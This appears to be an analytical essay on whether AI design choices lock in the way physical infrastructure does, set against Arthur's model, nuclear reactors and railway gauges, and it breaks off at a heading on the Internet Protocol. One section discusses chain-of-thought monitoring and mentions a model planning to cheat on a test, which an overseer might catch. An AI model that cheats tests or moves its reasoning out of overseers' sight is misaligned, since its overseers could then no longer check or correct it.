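# Why AI training paradigms may resist lock-in unlike physical infrastructure

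## What lock-in is and why it matters for a safer AI design

Lock-in occurs when a technology stays dominant because each user would lose more than they would gain by switching, even if another design is better. Economists study it as a form of path dependence, which *Path Dependence* by Puffert defines as the dependence of economic outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes rather than on current conditions alone. The standard examples involve physical equipment, such as the width of railway track, the layout of typewriter keys and the type of reactor in nuclear power stations. Lock-in also matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some ways of building an AI system may be safer than others, and developers may adopt a safer one under conditions that later change. Whether they would then keep it depends on how strongly the design locks them in.

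Lock-in usually results from increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Manufacturers get better at making a product the more of it they make, and users gain when their equipment works with everybody else's. Switching cost, which is what one actor must spend or give up to move from one design to another, then keeps existing users in place. For an AI developer, it includes retraining, new tools and lost experience. Puffert points out that durable equipment alone keeps a design in use only until the equipment wears out. A standard outlives the machines built to it when the parts of a system wear out at different times and each replacement has to fit what remains.

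### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the best-known mathematical model of the mechanism. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that chance events can steer an economy onto a technological path that is not necessarily efficient, could not have been predicted from supply and demand, and is hard to change with ordinary taxes and subsidies. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), contains the steps of the argument.

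Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when the old equipment gives out. Each takes whichever technology pays more at that moment and holds it from then on. Half of them, the R-type, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, the S-type, prefer B. An outside observer knows all the payoffs but not the order of arrival, so that to the observer each arrival looks like the toss of a fair coin. The payoffs are as follows, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters and r and s measure the strength of increasing returns for each type:

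| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type (prefers A) | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type (prefers B) | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

An S-type adopter gives up on B as soon as a_S + s·n_A is larger than b_S + s·n_B. Rearranged, the condition is:

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

Lock-in to A begins when A's lead exceeds the S-type's preference for B divided by the strength of increasing returns. From then on, both types choose A, so every choice widens its lead and B never recovers. Likewise, lock-in to B begins when B's lead exceeds the other type's preference for A divided by the strength of increasing returns. Between these two thresholds, the lead moves up and down at random.

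Suppose that, before anyone has adopted either technology, B is worth 60 to an S-type adopter and A is worth 50, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. The S-type's preference for B is then 10, and A needs a lead of 10 / 0.5 = 20 adopters to offset it. With 50 adopters of A and 30 of B, both technologies are worth 75 to the S-type, and after one more adoption of A, every later S-type adopter chooses A too. Puffert tabulates a version with a preference of 2 and returns of 0.1 per adopter, where the required lead is again 20 because it depends only on the ratio of the two. The odds change if one type has a stronger preference than the other. If the S-type's preference is tripled to 30, A needs a lead of 60 while B still needs only 20, so A wins one time in four.

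If both preferences stay at 10, the thresholds move away quickly as the returns weaken. The last column below uses the standard result that a random walk takes, on average, the square of a given lead in steps to reach that lead on either side.

| Payoff added by each earlier adopter | Lead needed for lock-in | Average number of adoptions before one side has that lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
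| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | no lead is enough | never |

As the returns approach zero, the required lead grows without limit. At zero, R-types always take A and S-types always take B, so the market shares drift towards one half each. A technology with weak increasing returns may therefore never lock in a field that has few adopters. Arthur also notes that returns can rise at first and then level off once there is nothing more to learn from experience, and then the two technologies may keep sharing the market.

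Arthur's model assumes that adopters choose once and that the version they choose never changes. This assumption fits AI badly, because a company that trains a new generation of models every year or so chooses again each time, and its earlier decision constrains it only through the cost of switching. The size of that cost therefore matters more for AI than it does in Arthur's model, which does not include it as a separate quantity.

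### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

In Arthur's basic model, neither technology is better, and adopters simply have different tastes. He used a variant to argue that lock-in can also be inefficient. In this variant, everyone has the same payoffs. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 but rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after, although B would have the higher payoff once it had passed thirty adoptions.

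In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that this happens often in practice. They argue that if everyone can see the whole table and payoffs depend on the final number of users, adopters will choose B from the start. If nobody can see it, choosing A was no mistake given the information at the time, even if people regret it later. Avoidable lock-in to an inferior technology requires that somebody knows B is better and still fails to profit from that knowledge. Such a person could, for instance, buy the rights to B, sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the loss from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the conditions for avoidable lock-in very restrictive, and documented cases correspondingly hard to find.

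Liebowitz and Margolis base their case largely on disputing the famous examples. The economic historian Paul David presented the QWERTY keyboard as an inferior layout that survived because typists trained on it and offices bought what typists knew. He repeated a claim that a typist who retrained on the rival Dvorak layout would recover the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis traced such claims to dubious experiments and, by Puffert's account, cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most. Puffert, who is more sympathetic to David, prefers an estimate of about ten percent but still accepts that switching would not be worth the cost. The videocassette is perhaps stronger evidence against the idea that an early lead decides which product wins. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years, but the rival VHS format, which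 had a longer playing time, outsold it within months of arriving.

David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that his critics were attacking a claim he did not need. He wrote that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, so a shortage of proven market failures does not show that history is unimportant. Puffert adds that the interesting cases involve imperfect foresight, where a technology may lock in before anyone knows how well the alternatives would have performed. He also offers a strong counterexample, the small coal wagons of British railways. One historian estimates that larger modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. Yet the small ones stayed in use until nationalisation after the Second World War, because ownership was scattered, regulation protected the owners, and the railways would have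 saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. Whether this counts as avoidable lock-in depends on what the necessary legal changes would have cost, which nobody has worked out. Defenders of path dependence also often cite Robin Cowan's study of nuclear reactors.

On balance, the critics are more convincing about keyboards and videocassettes, but the defenders have shown that costly designs can last where ownership and rules are fragmented. Liebowitz and Margolis are confident that people who bear the cost of an inferior technology will find a way out of it. A safer AI design may be inferior for the developer, who pays for the safety while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, developers would then find a way out of the safer design too. For it to last, it would need roughly the kind of persistence that they consider rare.

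### The three layers of an AI paradigm

An AI paradigm is the combination of architecture, training method and medium of reasoning that developers use to build a generation of AI systems. The architecture is the fixed pattern of computation in a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than from hand-written rules. The training method sets those numbers. A model may learn, for example, by predicting the next word in a large body of text, or by reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward when its output succeeds. The medium of reasoning is the form of the system's intermediate steps, which are either text that people can read or internal lists of numbers that they cannot.

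These layers need to be considered separately because one can persist while another changes. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes how the transformer displaced both the convolutional networks that had dominated image recognition and the recurrent networks that had dominated language. Researchers still trained their networks by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Developers of reasoning models later kept the transformer but changed how they trained it. The claim that "AI is locked in" is therefore unclear unless it specifies a layer. If a system's safety depends on its medium of reasoning, a permanent architecture is not enough to keep it safe.

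The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into short units, called tokens, and represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention calculates how relevant the other tokens are to a given token and adds a weighted mixture of their vectors to its own. A second operation then processes each vector separately. After a fixed number of layers, a language model produces a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers originally designed the transformer for translation, but Fishman and Hancox-Li report that by 2022 transformers held the top five places on the largest image-classification benchmark and the leading positions in speech recognition, and that researchers were applying them to autonomous driving and protein folding.

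A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself between the question and its answer. A transformer performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token, so it needs several tokens to work through a problem with more steps than that. Asked to multiply 17 by 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then read both results back and add them to get 408. An overseer can read this text too, and may see a plan to cheat on a test before the model carries it out. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, and here it comes mostly from the chain of thought. This monitoring has limits, since the text can leave out things that influenced the answer. The alternative is latent reasoning, which a model carries out in its internal vectors and never writes down. Readable reasoning is a fairly clear example of a design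 that may be safer but that a developer might have reasons to abandon, and it is the subject of the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

### How much path dependence is there in machine learning?

Fishman and Hancox-Li think AI research has a great deal of lock-in. Researchers have put enormous amounts of time into software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and have built up skills and intuitions about how to make neural networks work. Anyone developing a different kind of method has none of this support and little prospect of reward, so Fishman and Hancox-Li consider the switching cost extremely high. They also argue that the direction of the field is partly arbitrary. In metric learning, which teaches systems to judge how similar two items are, a decade of published advances contained very little progress after accounting for growth in computing power. When researchers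 applied some of the engineering improvements found in transformers to older convolutional networks, the older networks became competitive again on large image collections.

This is good evidence that fashion and accident shape research, but more mixed evidence of lock-in. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe the difficulty of leaving neural networks altogether, for instance by building a Bayesian image classifier with comparable abilities. Moving from one neural network to another is much easier, because the libraries, the training procedure and most of the skills carry over. In their example of the convolutional networks, if the older design could have done about as well, then a whole field left it for a modest advantage, which suggests that lock-in was weak.

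In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) compares early decisions about AI with the political decisions that settled railway gauges in the nineteenth century. He expects choices of architecture, algorithm, data and training to leave lasting traces, which he calls "foundational imprints", in later systems. He also suggests that behaviour instilled by training may pass from one generation of models to the next. This is plausible, but he does not estimate what it would cost a developer to undo such a choice. His historical analogies, which he describes as mainly heuristic, give a reason to look for lock-in in AI but do not show how strong it is.

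The opposing view, found mostly in informal online discussion about AI safety, is that AI research is at best a weak case of lock-in because researchers go wherever results are better. Suppose most people train systems by writing down a reward in advance, and a leading laboratory then shows conclusively that learning the reward from human judgements works better. On this view, researchers would switch, even if their textbooks and libraries made the old method more comfortable. People who hold this view accept that habit and tools slow such a change, but they doubt that habit could withstand a strong incentive as the QWERTY keyboard has. This is a judgement about how researchers behave rather than a measurement, though it fits the spread of the transformer rather well.

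### When a developer would keep a safer design

The case for weak lock-in rests on five claimed differences between AI and physical infrastructure. Retraining a model is cheap compared with rebuilding a power station or relaying a railway. The hardware is general-purpose, so the same chips can run many designs. Researchers publish their methods, and a rival can copy an alternative without having to invent it. Many developers build AI systems, so one company's restraint doesn't bind the others. And no body certifies AI designs, so there is no chokepoint, meaning a body or supplier that every developer must go through and that can refuse them. None of these claims is obviously true without qualification. For example, designs that happen to suit existing chips may have an advantage, a pattern computer scientists call the hardware lottery.

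A rough condition helps to show what each difference would change. It is a deliberate simplification and does not come from Arthur or his critics. A developer keeps the safer design while

G < S + C + P

where G is the gain from leaving, S is the switching cost, C is the benefit of compatibility that the developer would lose, and P is the expected penalty, meaning the size of any penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

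In a hypothetical case, a developer expects to earn an extra $50 million over the life of its next model by moving from readable to latent reasoning. New training and tools would cost $20 million, and lost compatibility with customers' monitoring software would cost $10 million. A one-in-ten chance of a $100 million penalty adds $10 million, bringing the expected cost to $40 million, so the developer switches. If the chance of the penalty were three in ten, the expected cost would be $60 million and the developer would keep readable reasoning. A regulator could therefore keep a design in use even where technical lock-in is weak, provided that developers find the threat of a penalty credible.

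Cheap retraining and general-purpose hardware both reduce S. Open publication reduces it further for everyone who follows the first company to leave, and may also raise G, because rivals can see that the alternative works. P stays small because there is no certifying body. The number of developers matters because the condition has to hold for each of them separately, and the one with the most to gain will probably leave first. Its departure makes the safer design less of a common standard, which lowers C for those who remain and may lead the next developer to leave, reversing the process Arthur described. The comparison also depends on the time period, because a developer bears most of the switching cost once, while the gain may recur with every new model. A developer that would keep the safer design when planning for one model could therefore abandon it when planning for five.

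Weak lock-in also has advantages for safety. If developers can switch designs easily, they can more readily replace an unsafe design with a safer one. The safer design is harder to keep, for the reasons above, but it is also easier to return to if its replacement causes accidents or the law changes, because the industry has not rebuilt itself around that replacement. How easy depends partly on how long the safer design has been out of use, because it would gradually suffer from the same lack of tools and practical intuition that Fishman and Hancox-Li see in neglected research methods.

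## How light-water reactors became the standard

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and helps sustain the nuclear reaction. The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), used their history to illustrate Arthur's theory of competing technologies. He argued that light water dominates, despite a reputation for being inferior to its rivals, largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched.

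### The rival designs

A reactor splits uranium atoms, which release heat and neutrons that split more atoms. Most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and a coolant, a fluid that carries the heat towards the turbines. The main designs of the 1950s differed in which moderator and coolant they used.

| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Fuel in early plants | Main early backers |
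|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium | Britain and France |

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs few neutrons, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. Heavy water is scarce, making up about one part in 5,000 of natural water by Cowan's figure. Ordinary water costs almost nothing but absorbs more neutrons, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of the atoms that split easily. There are two kinds of light-water reactor. A boiling-water reactor makes steam in the core, while a pressurised-water reactor keeps the core water liquid and uses its heat to boil a separate supply.

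In the early 1950s nobody knew which design would produce the cheapest electricity. Cowan cites a 1954 survey of American cost estimates that put boiling water at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder reactor at 6.5, pressurised water at 6.8 and a sodium-graphite design at 10.3. The engineer who compiled the survey warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might fall within the margin of uncertainty. For a few years gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to win out worldwide. John Lindberg, a researcher on nuclear communication, explains in Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* that governments first built gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors partly because operators could refuel them without shutting them down, which suited making plutonium for weapons.

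### From submarines to power stations

The US Navy wanted a submarine engine that needed no air. Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, chose pressurised water. According to Cowan, he did so before his studies of the other reactor types were complete. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*, a design Lindberg describes as having superior characteristics but being less reliable. Pressurised water became the Navy's standard for submarines and aircraft carriers.

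The civilian programme grew directly out of this work. Rickover had been developing a reactor for an aircraft carrier, and when that project was in danger, he proposed a civilian station that would yield useful information for a later carrier. The station was built at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, even though the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government body that then controlled nuclear research, had wanted to do more research first.

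Naval contracts gave Westinghouse and General Electric years of practice with light water. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction, and the two companies had finished or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. In Arthur's model, a lead like this can decide the outcome. The two companies gained theirs because the Navy wanted to power ships, and it had no particular interest in cheap electricity.

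The AEC then subsidised several rounds of demonstration plants, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history prepared for the US Department of Energy. After the alternatives to light water failed in the second round, the AEC put most of its effort into light water. American utilities therefore never got to choose between mature versions of the different designs.

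### The fixed-price contracts and the European shift

In 1963 the United States had seven operating nuclear plants with a combined capacity of 660 megawatts, according to Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains*. That December a New Jersey utility ordered a single 650-megawatt plant, Oyster Creek, from General Electric. Under the turnkey contract, the manufacturer fixed the price before construction and bore any unforeseen costs. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes such plants as loss leaders, on which General Electric was prepared to lose a great deal of money to lead the industry if demand took off. Oyster Creek was projected to produce electricity at about 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, which Cowan puts at 60 percent below the AEC's figure from the year before.

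Demand did rise sharply. General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily on the 14 turnkey plants, as Gillespie and colleagues report, but many utilities took the low prices as a guide to what nuclear plants cost and ordered more without a fixed price. By the time the first full-scale commercial plants started up, utilities had ordered another 70 gigawatts of capacity. These orders ran far ahead of operating experience. According to Cowan, the largest light-water reactor that had operated for a full year by 1968 produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

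Liebowitz and Margolis suggest selling below cost to early adopters as a remedy when a better technology has fallen behind. With light-water reactors, the companies that already had the leading design did this, which widened the lead.

In Europe, the main rival to light water was the gas-graphite reactor. France hoped that Euratom, the European atomic energy community founded in 1957, would help spread the French version across the continent. The US government subsidised reactors in Europe, but only types already tested in the United States, which favoured Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries. According to Cowan, Europe's willingness to give up gas-graphite then reassured American utilities that light water was good, and the rush of American orders reassured the Europeans. France switched to light water in 1969. Britain held out longer with an advanced gas-cooled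 reactor, which had a poor start but was, by Cowan's assessment, more reliable than other types from the mid-1980s. By then Britain was preparing to build a pressurised-water reactor.

### What kept the design in place

Light-water reactors became the standard because of an early lead. Several mechanisms have kept them there, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Learning by building is closest to Arthur's model, but the evidence for it is mixed. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant lowered the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing the second lowered it by a further 4 percent. But Gillespie and colleagues find that real construction costs and building times in the United States rose throughout the period, a pattern they call a "reverse learning curve". About half of the utilities that invested in nuclear power bought only one reactor, so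 they had little chance to apply what they had learned. Manufacturers also kept moving to larger and more complex designs, and safety requirements grew. Experience may have lowered costs while these changes raised them by more. Experience seems to have helped more with running plants than with building them, since Lindberg notes that operators of several reactor types gradually got more output from the same capacity. The construction boom therefore depended more on buyers' expectations of savings than on actual savings.

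Light-water reactors also have a more straightforward advantage, which is their supplier network. A utility that buys one can use existing fuel factories, component makers and trained staff. X-energy, an American company developing a gas-cooled reactor called the Xe-100, has to pay to create part of this network itself before it has any commercial reactors to supply. The Xe-100 uses uranium particles with a protective coating, packed into pebbles. A factory under construction in Tennessee should produce 700,000 pebbles a year, enough for up to 11 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator issues licence for TRISO-X fuel facility*.

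Nuclear plants run for decades, which slows any change of design. Devanney's *Where did the turnkey contracts go* gives the contract price of Oyster Creek as $60 million, or over $600 million in today's money, which was less than the plant cost to build. Oyster Creek ran from 1969 to 2018. X-energy's first project, a 320-megawatt plant in Texas, is meant to run for 60 years, and Nuclear Engineering International puts its price at $2.4 billion. An owner can replace pumps and turbines during a plant's life but cannot turn a light-water reactor into a gas-cooled one, so one decision binds the owner for 40 to 60 years. In that time, a company that trained a new AI model every year would choose a design 40 to 60 times.

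Old light-water plants keep fuel factories, inspectors and trained operators in business, so they are available to each new buyer. This helps explain why utilities that needed a new plant kept ordering the same type, which the plants' long life alone does not explain.

Licensing rules are the remaining mechanism, and the only one that a government could remove by rewriting a document. No company may build or operate a commercial reactor in the United States without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory role in the 1970s. The main rules, known as Part 50, date from 1956. The NRC's *NRC Unveils First New Reactor Licensing Process in Decades to Speed Deployment* (2026) acknowledges that they "were built around light-water reactor technology". A developer with a different design had to identify the requirements that made no sense for it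 and apply for exemptions. For instance, a rule about how cooling water behaves in an accident is irrelevant to a gas-cooled reactor. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* calls this process cumbersome.

Regulators wrote detailed rules for light water because utilities were ordering it, and the rules then favored it further by making other designs slower and more expensive to license. Lindberg considers the problem worst in countries that copied the American approach, which he describes as highly prescriptive and legalistic. But the rules do not explain the initial choice of light water, because the AEC and the manufacturers had settled on it before most of the detailed requirements existed.

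### Was light water a poor choice?

Cowan's claim that light water was inferior is harder to establish than his claim about the head start. He defines the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the one to survive, so testing the claim requires estimating how heavy water or gas-graphite would have performed with the money and decades of development that light water received.

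Cowan's evidence comes partly from operating records up to 1987, in which heavy-water reactors did better than light-water ones. Light water does much better when national averages are compared, mainly because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but it still trails heavy water. Cowan acknowledges that these figures do not account for differences in national regulations. He also cites nuclear engineers who considered gas-cooled and other designs promising, some of them for safety reasons.

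Others think the choice was sound. Gillespie and colleagues write that light water proved the most economical and reliable technology in the AEC's experiments and demonstration plants. A blog post, Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, argues that three further decades of operation have justified much of the early optimism on technical grounds. The American record of the alternatives is not encouraging. A gas-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado started up in 1979 and closed after ten years because of repeated malfunctions and high repair costs, according to Canary Media's *X-energy gets federal environmental approval for Texas nuclear reactors*.

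This evidence does not settle which design was better, because light water already had years of naval engineering behind it when the AEC compared its demonstration plants, while Fort St. Vrain was nearly the only plant of its kind. Poor results could reflect a bad design or a good design with little experience behind it. A utility that ordered light water in 1966 was probably making a reasonable decision given what it knew. That is compatible with Cowan's account of why the utility faced such a one-sided choice, but the case falls well short of avoidable lock-in in the sense that Liebowitz and Margolis require.

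Civilian safety played little part in the selection. Rickover chose a reactor for warships, and Gillespie and colleagues summarise the civilian programme's stated aims as cheap energy for industry and American competitiveness in nuclear technology. Stricter safety requirements came later, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and were met by adding to the existing design. Lindberg sees little sign that accidents led governments or utilities to prefer other reactor types. He expects that a collapse of confidence in light water would be more likely to end nuclear power altogether than to prompt a switch to another type.

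Light-water reactors therefore show that a design can persist, but they are a poor example of a design kept because it is safer. The industry's attachment to them may even have delayed a safer alternative. X-energy expects the coated fuel of its Xe-100 reactor to contain radioactive material so well that the emergency planning zone could extend 400 metres from the plant, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional light-water reactor. Nobody has yet built an Xe-100 to confirm this.

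### Leaving light water in 2026

The NRC issued new licensing rules, called Part 53, in March 2026. They set safety standards for any type of reactor and let developers use risk analysis to show compliance, so a design without light water no longer needs a series of exemptions. Officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by perhaps half, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Part 53 is optional, and the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) that the older routes remain open. Congress called for such a framework in a 2019 law, so the rules took seven years to produce even with political support.

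In the same year the NRC approved the construction of three plants with new designs.

| Plant | Reactor | Coolant | Approval in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | TerraPower's Natrium, 345 megawatts | Liquid sodium | March |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 | Ordinary water | September |
| Long Mott, Texas | Four Xe-100 units, 320 megawatts in total | Helium gas | November |

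Kemmerer was the first reactor without light water to win approval in more than 40 years, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years For TerraPower* (2026). Long Mott received the first American construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). These gaps make the effect of the licensing rules look somewhat larger than it was, because American utilities ordered no new reactors of any type for decades after the mid-1970s, and Kemmerer was the first commercial reactor of any type that the NRC had approved for construction in nearly ten years.

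The permits also do not show what Part 53 can do. Kemmerer obtained its permit under the old Part 50, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*, and Power Magazine describes the Long Mott review as a Part 50 proceeding too. Both developers used a risk-assessment method that the industry had drawn up and the NRC endorsed in 2020. The old rules thus made it costly but not impossible to move away from light-water reactors, and regulators had begun to lower that cost some years before they replaced the rules.

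The plant at Clinch River shows how a new generation of reactors can keep the old technology. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) describes its reactor as a small modular reactor, a compact unit that can largely be built in a factory, but it is still a boiling-water design. An opinion article in Nuclear Engineering International, which predates these permits, predicts that most small reactors will also keep the old technology, because utilities prefer what they know and few want to take the risk of going first. On that view, changing the licensing rules will not do much by itself, because the suppliers, the skills and the operating record still favour light water.

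The two projects that don't use light water depend on the Department of Energy's demonstration programme for advanced reactors, which shares the cost with the developers. A construction permit doesn't guarantee a working plant. Each project also needs an operating licence, and Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, has not yet decided whether to build. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027.

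Lindberg, drawing on later work by Cowan and Staffan Hultén, lists three ways an industry can escape a locked-in technology: a crisis in the existing technology, a change in regulation, or a niche market where the newcomer has a special advantage. Long Mott benefits from the last two. Regulators have adapted their methods to designs like the Xe-100, and Dow wants high-temperature steam for its chemical works as well as electricity. But Dow signed its development agreement with X-energy in 2023 and does not expect the plant to start up until the early 2030s, so even a willing customer will have taken most of a decade to adopt an alternative to light-water reactors.

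## Railway gauge and the Internet Protocol

Light-water reactors owe their position to expensive plant, an established supplier network and licensing rules, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Comparing railway gauge with the Internet Protocol makes it easier to isolate the effect of expensive equipment. A railway is heavy plant that has to connect with its neighbours. The Internet Protocol is a set of rules that computers follow mostly in software, which costs almost nothing to copy, but it too is useful only between machines that share it. In 1886 the railways of the American South changed their gauge in two days, while the Internet is only about halfway through a change that engineers specified in 1998. If expensive equipment were the main source of lock-in, the railways should have taken longer to change than the Internet.

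### How gauges spread from neighbour to neighbour

Track gauge is the distance between the inside faces of the two rails. The most common gauge, 4 feet 8.5 inches or 1,435 mm, comes from coal lines near Newcastle, England, where the engineer George Stephenson did his early work on steam locomotives. He used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, adding half an inch to give the wheels more room. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had planned a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) argues that the line would almost certainly have had a different gauge if somebody else had built it.

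In Arthur's model, adopters care about the total number of other adopters. Railways care more about the lines next to them, because those are the ones they exchange wagons with. Puffert therefore placed 256 imaginary railway lines on a grid and let each choose between a broad and a narrow gauge. The value of a gauge to a line is

V = D + μM + νN

where D is the builder's opinion of the gauge as engineering, M is the number of neighbouring lines that use it, and N is the number of lines in the connected network that the builder would join. In the main version, μ is 1, ν is 0.08, and no builder's preference for one gauge over the other exceeds 0.5. A single neighbour can therefore outweigh any engineering preference. The first line in an empty region follows its engineer's taste, later lines copy it, and the area with a common gauge grows until it meets another. Existing lines then convert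 if the connections they gain are worth more than a conversion cost of 10. About four in five of the simulated histories ended with one gauge everywhere, and it was more than twice as likely to be the gauge of the first line built as the other one.

Stephenson, his pupils and other British engineers took his gauge to much of western and central Europe in the 1830s, and some local engineers built their track to fit British locomotives. The Netherlands and the German state of Baden chose wider gauges but converted when they needed through traffic with their neighbours. Russia and Spain also chose wider gauges and still have them. They exchanged little traffic with the core of Europe until their own networks had grown large, and by then conversion was expensive.

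Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* describes nine regions with their own standard gauges in the 1860s. The promoters of an early Ohio railway had bought a surplus locomotive from New Jersey, reportedly because they liked its whistle, and built their track to fit it. As a result, most of Ohio used a gauge of 4 feet 10 inches. In 1865 a train starting from an average point could reach only 18 percent of the continent's railway mileage without meeting a different gauge. By 1890 it could reach 90 percent.

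Stephenson's gauge won in North America because of where it was used. Most of the freight moving between the Midwest and the east coast began and ended on that gauge but crossed other gauges in between, so the railways in the middle had the most to gain from converting. Two American companies paid a substantial share of the cost of adding a third rail to a Canadian line between them. Engineers of the time seldom discussed which gauge was technically best, and many engineers today would prefer a slightly wider one.

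### The conversion of the American South in 1886

By the early 1880s, the South was the last large region of the United States with a different gauge, 5 feet. *The Ties that Bind* (Gross, 2016) explains why its railways did not convert one by one. A line at the edge of the region gained little by converting alone, because the change of gauge moved to the other end of its track. An interior line that converted alone would have been worse off.

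The same problem appears in one of Puffert's simulated histories, which ended with 176 lines on the broad gauge and 80 on the narrow. If a narrow-gauge line on the border, with equal numbers of neighbours on each gauge, converted alone, it would gain connections to 176 lines, worth 176 × 0.08 = 14.1, but lose its connections to the other 79, worth 6.3. The net gain of 7.8 is less than the conversion cost of 10, so the line does not convert. If all 80 lines convert together, they keep their links with each other and each gains at least 14.1, which more than covers the cost.

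The Southern railways could act together because most of the large ones belonged to the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that fixed freight rates. In February 1886 its members agreed on a date. On 31 May and 1 June, workers converted more than 13,000 miles of track, mostly by moving one rail three inches inwards. They converted over 1,500 miles of branch lines and sidings in the few days before and after. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, which matched the important Pennsylvania Railroad and was close enough to Stephenson's gauge for the same wagons to run on both.

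The companies had begun altering locomotives and wagons months before those two days, and they continued for months afterwards. Chest of Books' *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3* describes how one company converted about 200 miles between Rome, Georgia, and Selma, Alabama, a week early so that men from other divisions could watch and help.

The work was also cheap. Puffert cites an estimate of $150 a mile for track and equipment. Gross extrapolates from the accounts of the Louisville & Nashville, the largest railway in the region, to a total of about $1.2 million, or roughly $90 a mile. The expense was still substantial, as the Louisville & Nashville's share came to 37 percent of its net income for the year. But most of the original cost of a railway had gone into preparing the ground, which the crews could leave alone. Where spikes held the rails directly to wooden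 ties, workers pulled out the spikes, moved the rail over and drove in new ones.

Gross argues that without a cartel or common ownership, conversion might have come much later, because no single railway received the full benefit of converting. The cartel that made the change possible also held freight rates steady afterwards, so most of the gains did not reach its customers. Freight moved from steamships to railways, but Gross finds no evidence that total shipments grew.

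### Where the cost of equipment still mattered

Puffert's simulations suggest that physical plant matters despite the Southern conversion. Every simulated history ends with a single gauge if conversion is free, and fewer do as conversion becomes more expensive. Compatibility with neighboring lines keeps railways on the majority gauge, while the cost of conversion lets pockets of other gauges survive.

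Britain's Great Western Railway was a pocket of nonstandard gauge. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, chose a gauge of 7 feet and laid most of the rails on long timbers buried in the ground, which made them much harder to move than American rails. The company converted its lines in stages from 1868. According to Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn’t standardise Britain’s railway* (2021), workers converted the last 213 miles of track over a single weekend in May 1892. Spain has kept its broad gauge on most lines, and Puffert reported an estimate that converting them would cost $5 billion.

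In Australia, New South Wales persuaded two neighbouring colonies to adopt a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches, then changed its chief engineer and built to Stephenson's gauge instead. Removing the difference would have cost £15,000 to £20,000 in 1853. By 1913 the estimate had reached £12.1 million, and disputes between the government-owned railways over how to divide the bill delayed a solution for decades. The equipment made conversion expensive, but the governments let the expense build up by not agreeing to convert while it was still cheap.

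### Why version 4 of the Internet Protocol has lasted

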